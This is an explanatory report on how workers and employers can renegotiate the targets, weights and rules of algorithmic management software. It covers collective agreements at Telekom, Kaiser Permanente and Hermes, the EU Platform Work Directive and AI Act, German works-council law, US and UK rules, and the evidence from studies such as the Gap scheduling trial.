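Negotiations take time, and the rule that applies in the meantime affects which side is under more pressure to settle. If the target of 120 stays in force, the pickers lose their breaks for each week of talks, while the warehouse loses little. If managers have to suspend warnings for slow picking until the talks end, the warehouse has more reason to settle. A good interim rule also makes an exception for emergencies. The employer should be able to repair a dangerous fault at once and negotiate afterwards, and staff should be able to have a dangerous function paused without waiting for the next meeting.

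If the talks fail, someone else has to decide. Suppose the warehouse and its works council go to an arbitrator, with management proposing 115 and the council 100. An arbitrator who can choose any number may split the difference, which encourages both sides to start with extreme demands. In final-offer arbitration, she has to pick one of the two proposals. If she thinks 106 is fair, she will choose the council's 100 because it is 6 away, while management's 115 is 9 away. Management would have won with 110, which is only 4 away, so management has a reason to make a moderate offer. Final-offer arbitration suits disputes about a single number better than disputes about which data a system may use, for what purposes and for how long.

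IBM's rules name the chair of a conciliation board in advance, so the parties do not have to argue over who will chair it during a dispute. These German boards have members from both sides and can issue binding rulings on matters where the law requires the works council's consent. In Norway, a local dispute over control measures could go up to NHO and LO, whose representatives have more experience and are less involved in the dispute, but they can also disagree.

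The right to a ruling may also give a works council less power than it seems to. Bargmann doubts that a conciliation board would order Telekom to remove a system as large as Eightfold. Multinational companies can run their pilots abroad, then roll the software out worldwide and argue that exceptions for Germany are no longer practical. A works council is in a stronger position while the old method still exists. Telekom's recruiters worked in both the old systems and the new one during the pilot, which kept a return possible but gave them more work. Suriano worries that under this pressure they might accept the software's suggestions without checking them. For a pilot to be a fair test, the employer has to reduce other demands on the people running two systems.

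Expiry clauses that look alike can have opposite effects. If the employer's permission to use the system expires, the employer needs a new agreement and has a reason to negotiate. If only the limits on the system expire, staff need the new agreement, and the employer may gain by letting the old one lapse. The picker's representatives should therefore ask whether the warehouse would have to stop using the target when the agreement ends or would be free to set it at 140.

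### A joint body that can only recommend

The Kaiser agreement has many features of renegotiation, but its central body can't require a change. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive agreement of its kind at a major American healthcare employer. Seventeen union and seventeen management representatives worked on it for more than 150 hours, using interest-based bargaining, in which each side explains what it needs and why before anyone proposes terms. Unions and management then approved two main structures.

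A national task force with five members from each side discusses AI projects that affect at least two of Kaiser's regions, helps solve problems in introducing them and makes recommendations. More than 3,500 existing teams of frontline workers and managers are also to identify problems that AI might help with. Their ideas should spread to other regions, though the negotiators did not settle which body would link the teams to the task force.

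*AI and Technology* (2025), the agreement between Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, lets the task force discuss hiring, performance evaluation and "corrective action" (discipline). Managers must also tell the union, following local practice, about any new AI technology for monitoring productivity or performance. Disputes about that duty go through the procedures in local contracts. The task force is to develop its own methods for assessing whether the arrangement works, but the agreement sets no date for a review and specifies no result that would trigger one.

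The task force is therefore a form of consultation, judged by what happens when the two sides disagree. Its discussions don't replace local bargaining, where unions may have more power. Kochan and colleagues conclude that the agreement's opening principles set no clear, enforceable limits. Their conclusion is more convincing because they are sympathetic to the project. Kochan had presented both sides with a plan for involving workers before the talks, and both sides could suggest changes to a draft of the report.

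The wording on professional judgement shows how a disputed right can become a general aim. Union negotiators wanted protection for employees who don't follow an AI recommendation, including those without a professional licence. Managers pointed out that licensed clinicians are already legally responsible for their decisions, and the word "override" became contentious. The final text calls for human evaluation and the ability to intervene "as appropriate". That phrase can support either an employee who disagrees with the software's output or a manager who thinks the intervention was inappropriate.

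Enforcement became more complicated when the pay talks broke down. After two strikes, Kaiser ended national bargaining in February 2026 and settled with each local union. The AI agreement became an addendum to every local contract. OFNHP (2026), one of the Alliance's unions, told members that it could now file grievances over terms in its local contract, while joint programmes would continue under a separate partnership addendum. Whether a union could use a grievance to enforce the AI agreement's broader promises, and how far, is less clear.

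The parties had 120 days from ratification to set up the task force. Kaiser Permanente (2026) announced on 16 April that employees had ratified 52 local contracts, which puts the deadline no later than mid-August. In their July report, Kochan and colleagues advised Kaiser to appoint to the task force the executives who decide on technology purchases. Few of these executives had taken part in the talks, and some union negotiators had wondered who made the decisions.

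### What these agreements have changed

The clearest example of a change to a system already in use comes from Britain. According to Brunnerová and colleagues, a 2019 agreement between the GMB union and the delivery company Hermes required Hermes to modify its automated payment system so that drivers would receive at least the minimum wage and get their bonuses promptly, without having to claim them afterwards. The agreement also allowed the union to carry out safety assessments after incidents and gave drivers a way to contest the software's decisions. Although this was a first agreement about an existing system rather than a renegotiation of an earlier agreement, it shows that bargaining can change the software's rules.

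In Spain, the food delivery company Just Eat and two union federations reached an agreement through mediation in 2021. It gives couriers digital rights, such as the right to ignore company messages outside working hours, except in special circumstances or when the weekly schedule comes out. It also provides for a joint algorithm commission, through which the unions receive information about the software. Such a commission can help the unions find a problem, but they need further power to make the company fix it.

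| Agreement | What the parties can reopen | Who can do it | Changes to a setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Telekom, Eightfold pilot | The rules for each module, and whether it becomes permanent | Management and the group works council | None reported from the reviews; the parties updated the agreement in August 2024 |
| IBM Germany | The framework; a system's faulty recommendations | Management and the works council; employees can demand corrections | None reported by November 2022 |
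| Kaiser Permanente | Regional and national AI projects, for discussion and recommendations | Either side of the task force | None reported by July 2026 |
| Hermes | Individual automated decisions; safety problems after incidents | Drivers and the GMB union | The agreement itself required a new pay calculation |
| Just Eat Spain | Questions about the software, through the algorithm commission | Company and union representatives | None reported |

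The agreements may have worked even though no changes have been reported. IBM's ban may have kept harmful systems out, and Telekom's negotiators settled the most sensitive question, which data the software could use, before the pilot began. But both are examples of negotiation before launch, so they are weak evidence that people can get a setting changed once a system is running. Hermes is better evidence of that.

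### How common review clauses are

The best available count of agreements on AI comes from a survey that Brunnerová and colleagues carried out in 2023 for UNI Europa, a federation of service-sector unions, and the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, a German political foundation. Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* dates the report to December 2024. Of 148 responses from 32 countries, 90 included answers to the questions about bargaining. Of those 90 respondents, 20% had an agreement covering AI in their organisation or sector, 69% had none and 11% did not know. The survey cannot show how many of these agreements contain review clauses. Unions already interested in AI were probably more likely to reply, so the share with agreements may have been lower among all unions.

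In 2023, 42% of unions were negotiating or discussing AI, far more than had an agreement. Among those without an agreement, the most common reason given was that bargaining on AI had only just begun (17 answers). Other reasons included that it had not been necessary so far (12), that the employer refused to discuss AI (7), and that the union lacked power, resources or suitable laws (5).

Brunnerová and colleagues also analysed 30 agreements that mention AI or algorithmic management, half of them Spanish. Twenty-two of the 30 cover training, and 18 cover union involvement in introducing new technology. Only three deal with monitoring workers, and only one with using AI in recruitment, the organisation of work or assessment. Most of the targets, weights and thresholds fall under these last subjects. The classification has no category for review dates, triggers or deadlock, so it would not identify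 an agreement with an excellent review clause.

A second round of research has since found many more AI clauses in agreements from Spain and Italy, according to WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* (2026), an interview about the project. Spain's national framework calls for provisions on AI or digitalisation in new agreements. Italian negotiators often name a particular technology, such as a chatbot in a call centre, and attach rules to it. Naming the technology makes a later review easier because both sides know which system they are reviewing. Oliver Philipp of the Friedrich Ebert Foundation warns in the interview that even the best agreement is worthless if management ignores it.

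Collective agreements on algorithmic management are still rare compared with its use. WageIndicator's *AI, algorithmic management and collective bargaining in European services* (2026) reports that 67% of European employers monitor workers with AI or algorithmic management, and that almost none of this monitoring is regulated. Euronews reports that in October 2025 UNI Europa knew of 23 European agreements that mentioned algorithmic management. The counts use different definitions, but all of them suggest that most workers managed by software have no agreement about it to renegotiate.

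### Why employers object

Employers have several good reasons to resist renegotiation. Kaiser's managers most often raised speed, arguing that AI is developing quickly, competitors will not wait, and slow decisions can harm patients as well as profits. The talks support this concern. If all 34 negotiators attended throughout, they spent over 5,000 working hours on an agreement that did not decide the use of any AI system.

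Union negotiators replied that leaving staff out causes delay, because design flaws then appear only after the purchase. They described tools that Kaiser had bought before asking staff, and others where staff gave advice that never made it into the final product. These are individual experiences, and nobody compared how long projects took with and without early involvement. Delay is a weaker objection to reviewing a system already in use, since the review does not hold up its launch. The review can still delay later improvements, so the employer needs the emergency exception and short deadlines for those.

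Expertise is another concern. Managers who buy technology for Kaiser said that evaluating it takes specialist knowledge, and doubted that busy union representatives could give useful advice on complex products. Frontline staff answered that they know how a tool will fit into the work and what patients need. Both can be right about different questions. A specialist can better explain how giving short nights more weight would change the schedules, but choosing the weight is still a value judgement.

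Trade secrets pose a harder problem, because an employer's contract with its vendor may forbid it to disclose how the software works. Kaiser's managers opposed union seats on existing technology committees partly because those committees discuss confidential and financial matters. People may also manipulate a score once they know exactly how it works. But representatives can often negotiate without the code. At Telekom they settled which four criteria the software may compare, although Suriano describes the algorithm as a black box. Representatives can also ask for the software's results on test cases and sign confidentiality agreements. These methods work less well if the harm comes from an interaction that only the vendor can examine.

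The broadest objection to renegotiation is based on the employer's right to manage. An employer answers to customers, regulators and owners for its results, while an arbitrator who picks the wrong target loses nothing. Patients and customers also have interests, but they usually take no part in the negotiations. Large companies also want one system for everyone; Telekom, for example, sought uniform rules across the group. A manager at Kaiser feared that a promise to involve workers from a project's "inception" would cause many grievances, because ideas start in so many places that nobody could say when inception was.

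Unions can reply that employers already negotiate over pay and hours, and that targets should be negotiated too. A picker who can comfortably handle 106 items an hour but has to handle 120 is doing 13% more work for the same wage. If the wage is negotiable and the target is not, the employer can use the software to change a bargain that it could not reopen in negotiations. This argument is strong for targets, schedules and the use of scores in discipline, but weaker for the choice of vendor or programming method, which affects staff less directly. Patients also need safety limits that neither side can trade away.

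Some managers at Kaiser had a more practical doubt. They told the researchers privately that they had seen little value come from existing joint committees and did not expect another one to do better. Union negotiators suspected this and were frustrated that managers would not say it openly. The doubt is reasonable for a committee that only talks, but it supports giving the committee a specific decision to make as much as it supports having no committee.

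### Workplaces without a union or works council

An employer without a union can copy many parts of the procedure, such as publishing a list of its AI systems, paying for an independent expert and reviewing each system on a fixed date. Kochan and colleagues think such employers could adapt Kaiser's methods, but question whether workers' input would influence decisions without some form of collective power. Many companies ask frontline staff how to make a tool run well but let only managers decide what it is for.

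To get closer to renegotiation, the employer has to give up some control in advance. The warehouse employer could promise that the pick-rate target will lapse every six months unless an elected staff panel approves a new one. It could also promise that an outside arbitrator will decide if the panel refuses. In the United States, the employer would first need legal advice, since labour law limits employers' power to create and control committees on working conditions.

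Such promises are weaker than a union contract because the employer can usually withdraw them, perhaps the first time the panel says no. Writing the promise into individual employment contracts makes withdrawal harder, but each worker would then have to enforce it against her own employer. Panel members also need to be protected from dismissal and given time off from their normal work. At the current target, a picker misses 240 items during a two-hour meeting, and if she has to make them up, she is unlikely to stand for election again.

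## What the law requires once a system is in use

Employers have five kinds of legal duty concerning systems already in use, which they cannot withdraw as they could a promise to negotiate. An employer may have to monitor the system, tell workers about it, consult them before changing it, get their agreement to the change, or change the system even if it would rather not. Under a duty to tell, the employer would have to explain to the picker why her routes grew longer, and under a duty to consult, it would have to meet her representatives. Only a duty to get agreement or to change the system could lower her target against the employer's wishes.

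The EU has two main laws on the subject. The Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) covers work organised through apps and websites, such as food delivery. The AI Act covers AI systems whose uses are on a high-risk list, including many in hiring and management. Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils a say over technology that can monitor staff. In the United States and the United Kingdom, employees depend mostly on unions.

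| Law | Who is covered | What it compels | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | People working through digital platforms in the EU | Watching, telling and hearing; changing the system if it infringes certain rights | Data protection authorities, other national authorities and courts |
| AI Act | People affected by high-risk AI systems | Watching and telling; suspending a system that presents a risk | National market surveillance authorities |
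| Works Constitution Act, section 87(1) no. 6 | German employees with a works council | Agreeing | A conciliation board and the labour courts |
| US National Labor Relations Act | Private-sector employees with a union | Bargaining, with no duty to agree | The National Labor Relations Board |
| UK employment and data protection law | Mainly employees with a recognised union or a consultation arrangement | Telling and hearing; bargaining over pay, hours and holidays | Tribunals, the Central Arbitration Committee and the data protection regulator |

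### The Platform Work Directive, article by article

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The directive applies to companies that organise such work at a customer's request and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. Wray (2026) notes in *The Platform Work Directive*, a guide for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), that even a GPS tracker or a working-time recorder can count as monitoring. The directive does not cover a picker with an ordinary warehouse job, even if her software is very similar to a delivery app.

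Suppose instead that a delivery app begins sending a courier on longer rides after an update. Under Article 9, the platform has to tell her in writing which decisions its systems take or support, which main parameters they use and the relative importance of those parameters. She must receive this by her first working day, before any change that affects her working conditions, and whenever she asks. Her representatives are entitled to a more detailed version. The platform would therefore have to disclose that the system now gives more importance to customers' waiting times than to riding distance, though probably not the exact weights.

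Under Article 10, platforms must evaluate how individual automated decisions affect people. They must do this at least every two years and involve workers' representatives. The staff who carry out the evaluation must have the authority to override the software, and the platform may not punish them for using it. The software may change every few months, so two years is a long time between evaluations.

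The same article requires the platform to act if the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed someone's rights. The platform must prevent such decisions in future and, where appropriate, modify the system or stop using it. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a 2020 ruling in Bologna that Deliveroo's system unlawfully cut riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. A similar finding in an evaluation would trigger the duty. Longer rides might not, because a platform can exhaust a courier without discriminating against her or infringing a specific right. The platform also runs the evaluation, so it is the first to judge whether it has to change anything.

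Article 11 covers single decisions. The courier can ask for an explanation, and must receive written reasons if the platform suspends her account or refuses to pay her. She can also request a review, which the platform has to answer within two weeks. Such reviews can be important. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, reported by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing.

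If a decision infringed the courier's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation, and must also act to avoid similar decisions. One successful appeal can lead to a change that protects her colleagues. The deadline is unclear because the correction is due within two weeks of "the adoption of the decision". If that means the original decision, a courier who complains on the tenth day could still be waiting for an answer when the deadline passes.

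Article 12 comes closest to addressing the problem of longer rides. The platform must assess whether its systems could cause accidents, stress or physical strain, and introduce protective measures with workers' participation. It must not use the systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers or endangers their health. This could apply to a setting that is lawful and non-discriminatory but too demanding. But the directive does not define undue pressure, and Article 12 protects only people who have, or legally should have, an employment relationship. Articles 9 to 11 also protect the self-employed, apart from an exception in Article 11 for some business users.

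Under Article 13, platforms have to inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to introduce these systems or substantially change their use. The representatives may choose an expert to help them. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it has to pay for the expert, provided the costs are proportionate. Wray wants representatives to have expert help with all the rights on algorithmic management, since they may need it just as much to understand an evaluation under Article 10. Where workers have no representatives, Article 14 requires the platform to inform them directly but not to ask for their views.

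The enforcement rules are strictest for Articles 7 to 11. Data protection authorities supervise their data protection aspects and can impose fines up to the higher ceiling in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. For Articles 12 and 13, each country sets its own penalties, which must be effective and proportionate. The rule on undue pressure may therefore be much stronger in some countries than in others.

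Regulators could impose large fines even before the directive's deadline. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

Other provisions address the obstacles to feedback described earlier. Platforms must give workers a way to communicate privately with one another and may not monitor those conversations. If a worker presents facts suggesting that a platform dismissed her for using her rights, the platform generally has to prove that it had another reason. Courts can order the platform to disclose relevant evidence, even if it contains confidential information such as trade secrets.

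### Four countries met the deadline

A directive obliges governments to write its rules into national law, a step called transposition. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), citing the news site EUobserver, reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had done this by the 2 December 2026 deadline. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published work plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into effect.

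The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted only three countries, and Lithuania was not among them. They found that eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Bronowicka and Kocher report in *Employees without Employers* (2026) that Germany's upper house, which represents the federal states, had asked the government to present a bill in time. The Dutch government was further along. Eurofound's *Draft Platform Work Act* (2026) describes a bill on which public consultation closed on 24 August.

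In a country that has missed the deadline for putting the directive into national law, a courier generally cannot sue a private platform for breaking a rule that exists only in the directive. She still has her rights under the GDPR and existing national law, but may have no right to an expert or to an evaluation every two years. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively".

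The Commission can also take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive that protects whistle-blowers. Such fines give governments a reason to hurry, but the money does not go to the workers who lacked protection during the delay. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions warn other countries plan to weaken existing labour laws. The directive forbids governments to use it as grounds for reducing platform workers' existing protection.

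### What the AI Act requires after launch

The AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes those used for recruitment, promotion and dismissal, for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance, and for allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits. The Act divides responsibility for these systems between the vendor, which it calls the provider, and the employer.

Article 26 requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Employers must also follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. An employer that has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed must suspend use and notify the vendor and the authorities.

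*Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, summarises the employer's duties as informing workers beforehand and ensuring human oversight. This omits the duties to monitor and suspend, which matter most once a system is running. But it fairly describes what workers can expect, because Article 26 does not give them a right to be consulted before or after launch, though other laws may.

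Article 72 of the AI Act requires the vendor to keep monitoring its systems after selling them. The vendor needs a plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's life, and employers can supply some of the data. This monitoring could help trace a fault that appears at several workplaces. However, its purpose is to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, for example on accuracy and human oversight. A system can meet all of them and still set a picking target that is too high, and Article 72 does not oblige the vendor to ask the pickers about it.

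National authorities can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching these duties, with lower limits for smaller companies. The duties for high-risk workplace systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards companies need were not ready. Anyone relying on Article 26 or 72 should therefore check whether it already applies.

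The Act can also complicate renegotiation, because an employer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the vendor's legal duties, including the assessment required before sale. Changes that the vendor planned for and assessed in advance do not count as substantial modifications. A works council that may later want a different weight or threshold should ask before the purchase which values the vendor's assessment covers.

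As Aloisi and De Stefano note, the Act does not cover management software outside its definition of AI, such as a spreadsheet rule that flags slow packers. The GDPR still applies to the workers' personal data, but it is not designed to give them collective control over how an employer sets such a rule.

### Germany's duty to agree

German works councils have the strongest right described here, and one of the oldest. Since 1972, section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act has required employers to get the works council's agreement to introduce and use technology "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. The requirement therefore covers most software that records which employee did what, with or without AI.

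The right covers use as well as introduction, so it continues after launch. If an employer starts using a monitoring system in a new way without agreement, the works council can ask a labour court to stop the new use. The council also has a right to expert help, and since 2021 it has not had to show that it needs an expert when it has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The employer pays, but the two sides still have to agree on the expert and the fee.

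If the employer and the works council cannot agree about the system, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation board. Each side appoints the same number of members, and the two sides agree on an impartial chair or have a court appoint one. The members first vote without the chair. If there is no majority, they discuss the matter again and then vote with the chair. The board's decision takes the place of an agreement. A side that thinks the board has exceeded its discretion has two weeks to challenge the decision in court. The employer pays for the procedure, so a lack of money does not force the works council to give in.

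In the warehouse, the board could rule that managers may not base warnings on individual pick rates in the weeks after a routing update. The works council would find it harder to bring the target of 120 items an hour before the board under no. 6, which concerns monitoring rather than how much work an employer may demand. To challenge the target, the council would probably have to rely on its separate rights over health protection or performance-related pay.

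The provision also may not cover an assistant that changes how people work but gives their employer no way to monitor them. In 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused a works council's request to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts in a web browser. The employer could not see the data from those accounts, and the court held that the provision did not apply.

Under German law, when a works agreement expires, its terms on matters that a conciliation board can decide continue to apply until another arrangement replaces them, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. An employer therefore cannot usually avoid limits on monitoring by letting the agreement expire. This protection depends on having a works council. Employees can elect one in any workplace with at least five permanent staff, but most small workplaces have none.

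### The planned Quality Jobs Act

The European Parliament wants rules like those in the Platform Work Directive for everyone with a job. In December 2025 it adopted a resolution, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, which asks the Commission to propose a law. The resolution cites survey evidence that fewer than half of those in work said their employer had told them about its use of digital technologies, and only 18% had received a detailed explanation. More than half of employers and managers said they had informed staff.

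The resolution would require consultation about updates as well as new systems. Any update that directly affects pay, evaluation, working arrangements, task allocation or working time would count as a decision likely to cause substantial changes. Under a 2002 directive, employers would then have to consult representatives on the update's aims, its effects on workload and safety, the data it uses and the arrangements for human review. The March update in the warehouse would qualify because it changed how the software allocated items. However, the directive exempts many small employers and does not require employers and representatives to agree.

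Parliament's resolution has no legal force because the Commission has to propose the law. Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* reports that the Commission's reply repeated its commitment to respond with legislation, but that it was waiting for the results of consultations with unions and employers. The second round ran from 20 July to 28 September, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). It covered transparent and "human-centred" automated decisions and protection from excessive monitoring, as well as subjects such as subcontracting and workplace safety.

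As of 9 December, the Commission planned to present the Quality Jobs Act on 15 December, and journalists had seen drafts. According to *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026), one draft would require governments to keep employers' use of algorithmic management proportionate and to consult unions and employers' groups. The drafts would also ban, with possible exceptions, the use of AI on workers' brain data to assess their cognitive abilities or monitor their cognitive state. *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (Euronews, 2026) describes a draft that would ban dismissals by algorithm, let unions request reviews of flawed systems and provide compensation for harm.

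Requesting a review is closer to renegotiation than receiving information is, because it lets a union raise a problem after launch. How much power this gives the union depends on who conducts the review and whether the employer must act on the result. The Commission could still change these provisions before presenting the bill, and Parliament and the member states could change them after that.

Unions want binding rules. In a statement carried by industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, the ETUC argued that the non-legislative options the Commission often considers would not improve poor working conditions. According to Pape, it also wants a human to remain in control of algorithmic management. Aloisi and De Stefano ask for more specific duties that would require employers to assess risks throughout a system's use, suspend harmful systems and remain responsible for software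 they bought from a vendor. They also want collective bargaining over the introduction and design of systems, because workers have no real influence if they hear about a system only shortly before it is installed.

Employers' groups object to the cost and complexity of further rules. BusinessEurope (2026), which represents employers across the EU, argues that good jobs result from competitiveness. According to Pape, it also fears that excessive regulation could damage competitiveness and negotiations between unions and employers. The German employers' confederation, BDA (2026), opposes limits on algorithmic management and warns that another law would fragment the rules further. It cites an estimate that widespread use of generative AI could add as much as €330 billion to GDP.

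That estimate is little guide to the cost of the proposed rules, many of which concern scheduling and monitoring software rather than generative AI. The concern about overlapping rules is stronger, since a delivery platform may already need to comply with the GDPR, the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive for the same piece of software. Parliament accepts part of this objection and, in its resolution, asks the Commission to avoid duplicate duties and keep the burden proportionate to an employer's size. A single duty to inform, consult and review, with one set of documents for all these laws, would meet some of the employers' concerns without removing workers' rights.

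### The United States and the United Kingdom

American employees without a union have no general right to be consulted about workplace software. If there is a union, the National Labor Relations Act requires private-sector employers to bargain in good faith over wages, hours and other conditions of employment. Those conditions can include a new form of surveillance or a productivity target linked to discipline. But neither side has to make concessions, and if talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer can usually put its final offer into effect.

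The right can be weaker while a contract is in force, because many contracts reserve decisions about technology to management. A union may then have to wait until the contract expires to demand talks about a system already in use. Only about 6% of private-sector employees belong to a union, and the same Act limits employers' power to set up staff committees as a substitute for unions.

Some American states directly regulate particular kinds of workplace. Since 2022, California has required large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of their quotas. A quota may not prevent people from taking their meal and rest breaks or using the toilet, and workers who believe theirs does can request their own speed data for the previous 90 days. If the picker worked in California and could not reach 120 items an hour without skipping breaks, she could ask a court to stop her employer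 from enforcing the target, without having to persuade anyone to negotiate. But the law would not help her get a slower pace for any other reason. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill that would have restricted the use of automated systems in discipline and dismissal.

British employees have somewhat broader rights to consultation. In organisations with at least 50 employees, a request from 2% of them (and at least 15 people) can start the process of setting up arrangements for informing and consulting staff. Under the standard terms, the employer must consult on decisions likely to cause substantial changes in how work is organised. Employers must also consult union safety representatives about the health and safety consequences of new technology. In both cases the employer makes the decision.

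A British union with enough support can obtain legal recognition against an employer's wishes. Recognition gives it the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. A scheduling program clearly affects hours, but an employer could argue that a picking target or a performance score falls outside all three. Unions can still bargain over those subjects if the employer agrees or if they have enough industrial power, as the GMB did at Hermes. Data protection law also gives individuals the right to challenge a significant decision made without meaningful human involvement.

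### From a legal rule to a software setting

Software may not apply a right or limit even when it is written into law. American scheduling laws are a useful test of this because several cities and the state of Oregon regulate the timing of shifts in detail. New York City's rules for fast-food restaurants require 14 days' notice of schedules and extra pay for later changes. If an employee closes one day and opens the next with less than 11 hours between the shifts, the employer must get the employee's written consent and pay them $100.

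Lynn, Kim and colleagues studied laws of this kind in *Regulating Algorithmic Management* (2025). They interviewed 38 people, including regulators, employers' lawyers, worker advocates, managers and workers. They found that institutional obstacles hindered efforts to encode the law in software, and that compliance also depended on how managers used the software day to day. Mismatches between what the software did and what regulators needed made enforcement harder. Interviews cannot show how often employers broke the rules, but the range of people interviewed makes it less likely that the difficulties are just one side's complaint.

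The invented shop shows how a small mismatch can defeat a law. Suppose a new law requires €20 in compensation for each short night and each shift change made less than 14 days ahead. The shop adds €20 per event to its labour costs, but nobody changes the program's definition of short notice, which is still 7 days. As before, schedule A costs €10,000 in wages and schedule B costs €10,300. With the 7-day threshold, the program counts 17 events in A and 5 in B:

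A = 10,000 + 17 × 20 = €10,340

B = 10,300 + 5 × 20 = €10,400

The program picks A, even if it gives the events no weight beyond the compensation. Under the law's 14-day threshold, however, A contains 29 events while B still contains 5:

A = 10,000 + 29 × 20 = €10,580

B = 10,300 + 5 × 20 = €10,400

Schedule B is now €180 cheaper, as well as better for staff. If payroll applies the law correctly, the shop pays the extra money without understanding why its schedules have become so expensive. If payroll takes its figures from the scheduling program, staff also lose €240 in compensation for the 12 events the program did not count. Head office can correct the mistake by changing one number, but first someone has to compare the program's definition with the law's.

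Other rules are harder to turn into a setting. A ban on short nights could become a hard limit, but a rule that permits them with written consent requires a step in which the employee can refuse. The vendor may have to build that step, and even then the software cannot verify that recorded consent was voluntary. A manager might also falsely record a change as the employee's request, which would avoid extra pay under many scheduling laws.

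To check this, an inspector needs the schedule as first published, every later version, and a record of who made each change and why. If the program overwrites the old schedule each time, it erases the evidence of late changes, and the shop may look fully compliant.

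## Whether changing the settings reduces harm, and at what cost

The fifth premise is that changing the settings reduces harm at an acceptable cost. Suppose the warehouse and its works council agree to lower the target from 120 items an hour to 105. The premise could be false even if everyone keeps the agreement. For example, the warehouse might give part of the work to agency staff whose target is still 120.

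Whether the lower target leaves pickers better off, whoever chose it, is a separate question from whether renegotiation produces better settings than the employer would have chosen alone or after a consultation. Most of the available studies address only one of these questions.

### What a convincing study would need

Researchers first need to know exactly what changed. If the target was lowered on 1 March and the routing software was updated the same week, they cannot tell which change helped.

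Researchers also need a comparison group. Suppose 40 pickers report back pain in December and 30 in March, after the target fell. At a similar site that kept the old target, the number falls from 40 to 34 because the Christmas rush is over. The lower target then accounts for about four fewer cases, not ten. Ideally, researchers would choose at random which sites get the lower target, because managers who volunteer for it may already treat their staff better.

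The study has to measure both harm and output, and check whether changing the settings has caused problems elsewhere. Pickers' backs may improve while their pay falls, customers wait longer or agency staff get hurt. The Alibaba packing trial, for example, measured output but not strain.

Serious harm is also rare, so studies of it need many workers. If 5% of pickers injure their backs each year and the lower target would reduce that to 4%, researchers need about 6,700 pickers on each target to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year at the usual threshold for statistical significance. They need more if injuries cluster at particular sites. Few employers have that many pickers, so most studies would have to measure more common problems, such as skipped breaks. Studies should also last long enough for researchers to see whether managers and workers find ways around the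 new rule.

Studies like this are scarce. Schulte, Kander and colleagues (2026), in *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, screened about 20,000 titles and abstracts on the hazards of AI for workers and kept 216 sources. Of these, 99 concern stress, fatigue and poor work-life balance caused by more intense work. Only 89 of the 216 are primary research, and most of those are cross-sectional, meaning researchers examined people at a single point in time. Such studies can show that monitored workers are more stressed, but not whether less monitoring would make them feel better.

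Schulte and colleagues found proposed controls (measures to reduce a hazard) for all 14 of their hazard categories, but they note that researchers have done little systematic work on them. Their review maps the literature without giving more weight to stronger studies, so the proposed controls are mostly untested ideas.

### Steadier schedules at Gap

Williams, Lambert and colleagues tested steadier schedules in 28 Gap clothing stores around San Francisco and Chicago between November 2015 and August 2016 (*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, 2018). Nineteen stores adopted new practices and nine served as a comparison. The researchers assigned only 25 of the stores at random, because the other three had helped to develop the practices and stayed in the group that used them.

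Managers in the 19 stores tried to standardise shift start and end times, and to give each person similar days and times every week. They offered a core group of part-time staff a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours a week. Staff could swap shifts through an app without involving a manager. Gap also paid for extra staff hours at 13 stores, at times when the researchers' analysis suggested that more staff would increase sales.

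| Measure | With the new practices | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that scheduled shifts fall at the same time of day (second quarter of 2016) | 66% | 62% |
| Shifts that began or ended at least 15 minutes away from the schedule | 41% | 46% |
| Staff who reported having input into which days they work | 75% | 66% |
| Staff who reported having input into how many hours they work | 53% | 42% |
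| Average hours worked per week (second quarter of 2016) | 18.3 | 19.9 |

Williams and colleagues call the improvement in schedules modest and acknowledge that much of the instability remained. In a separate 2019 publication, the team also reported evidence of benefits to workers' health.

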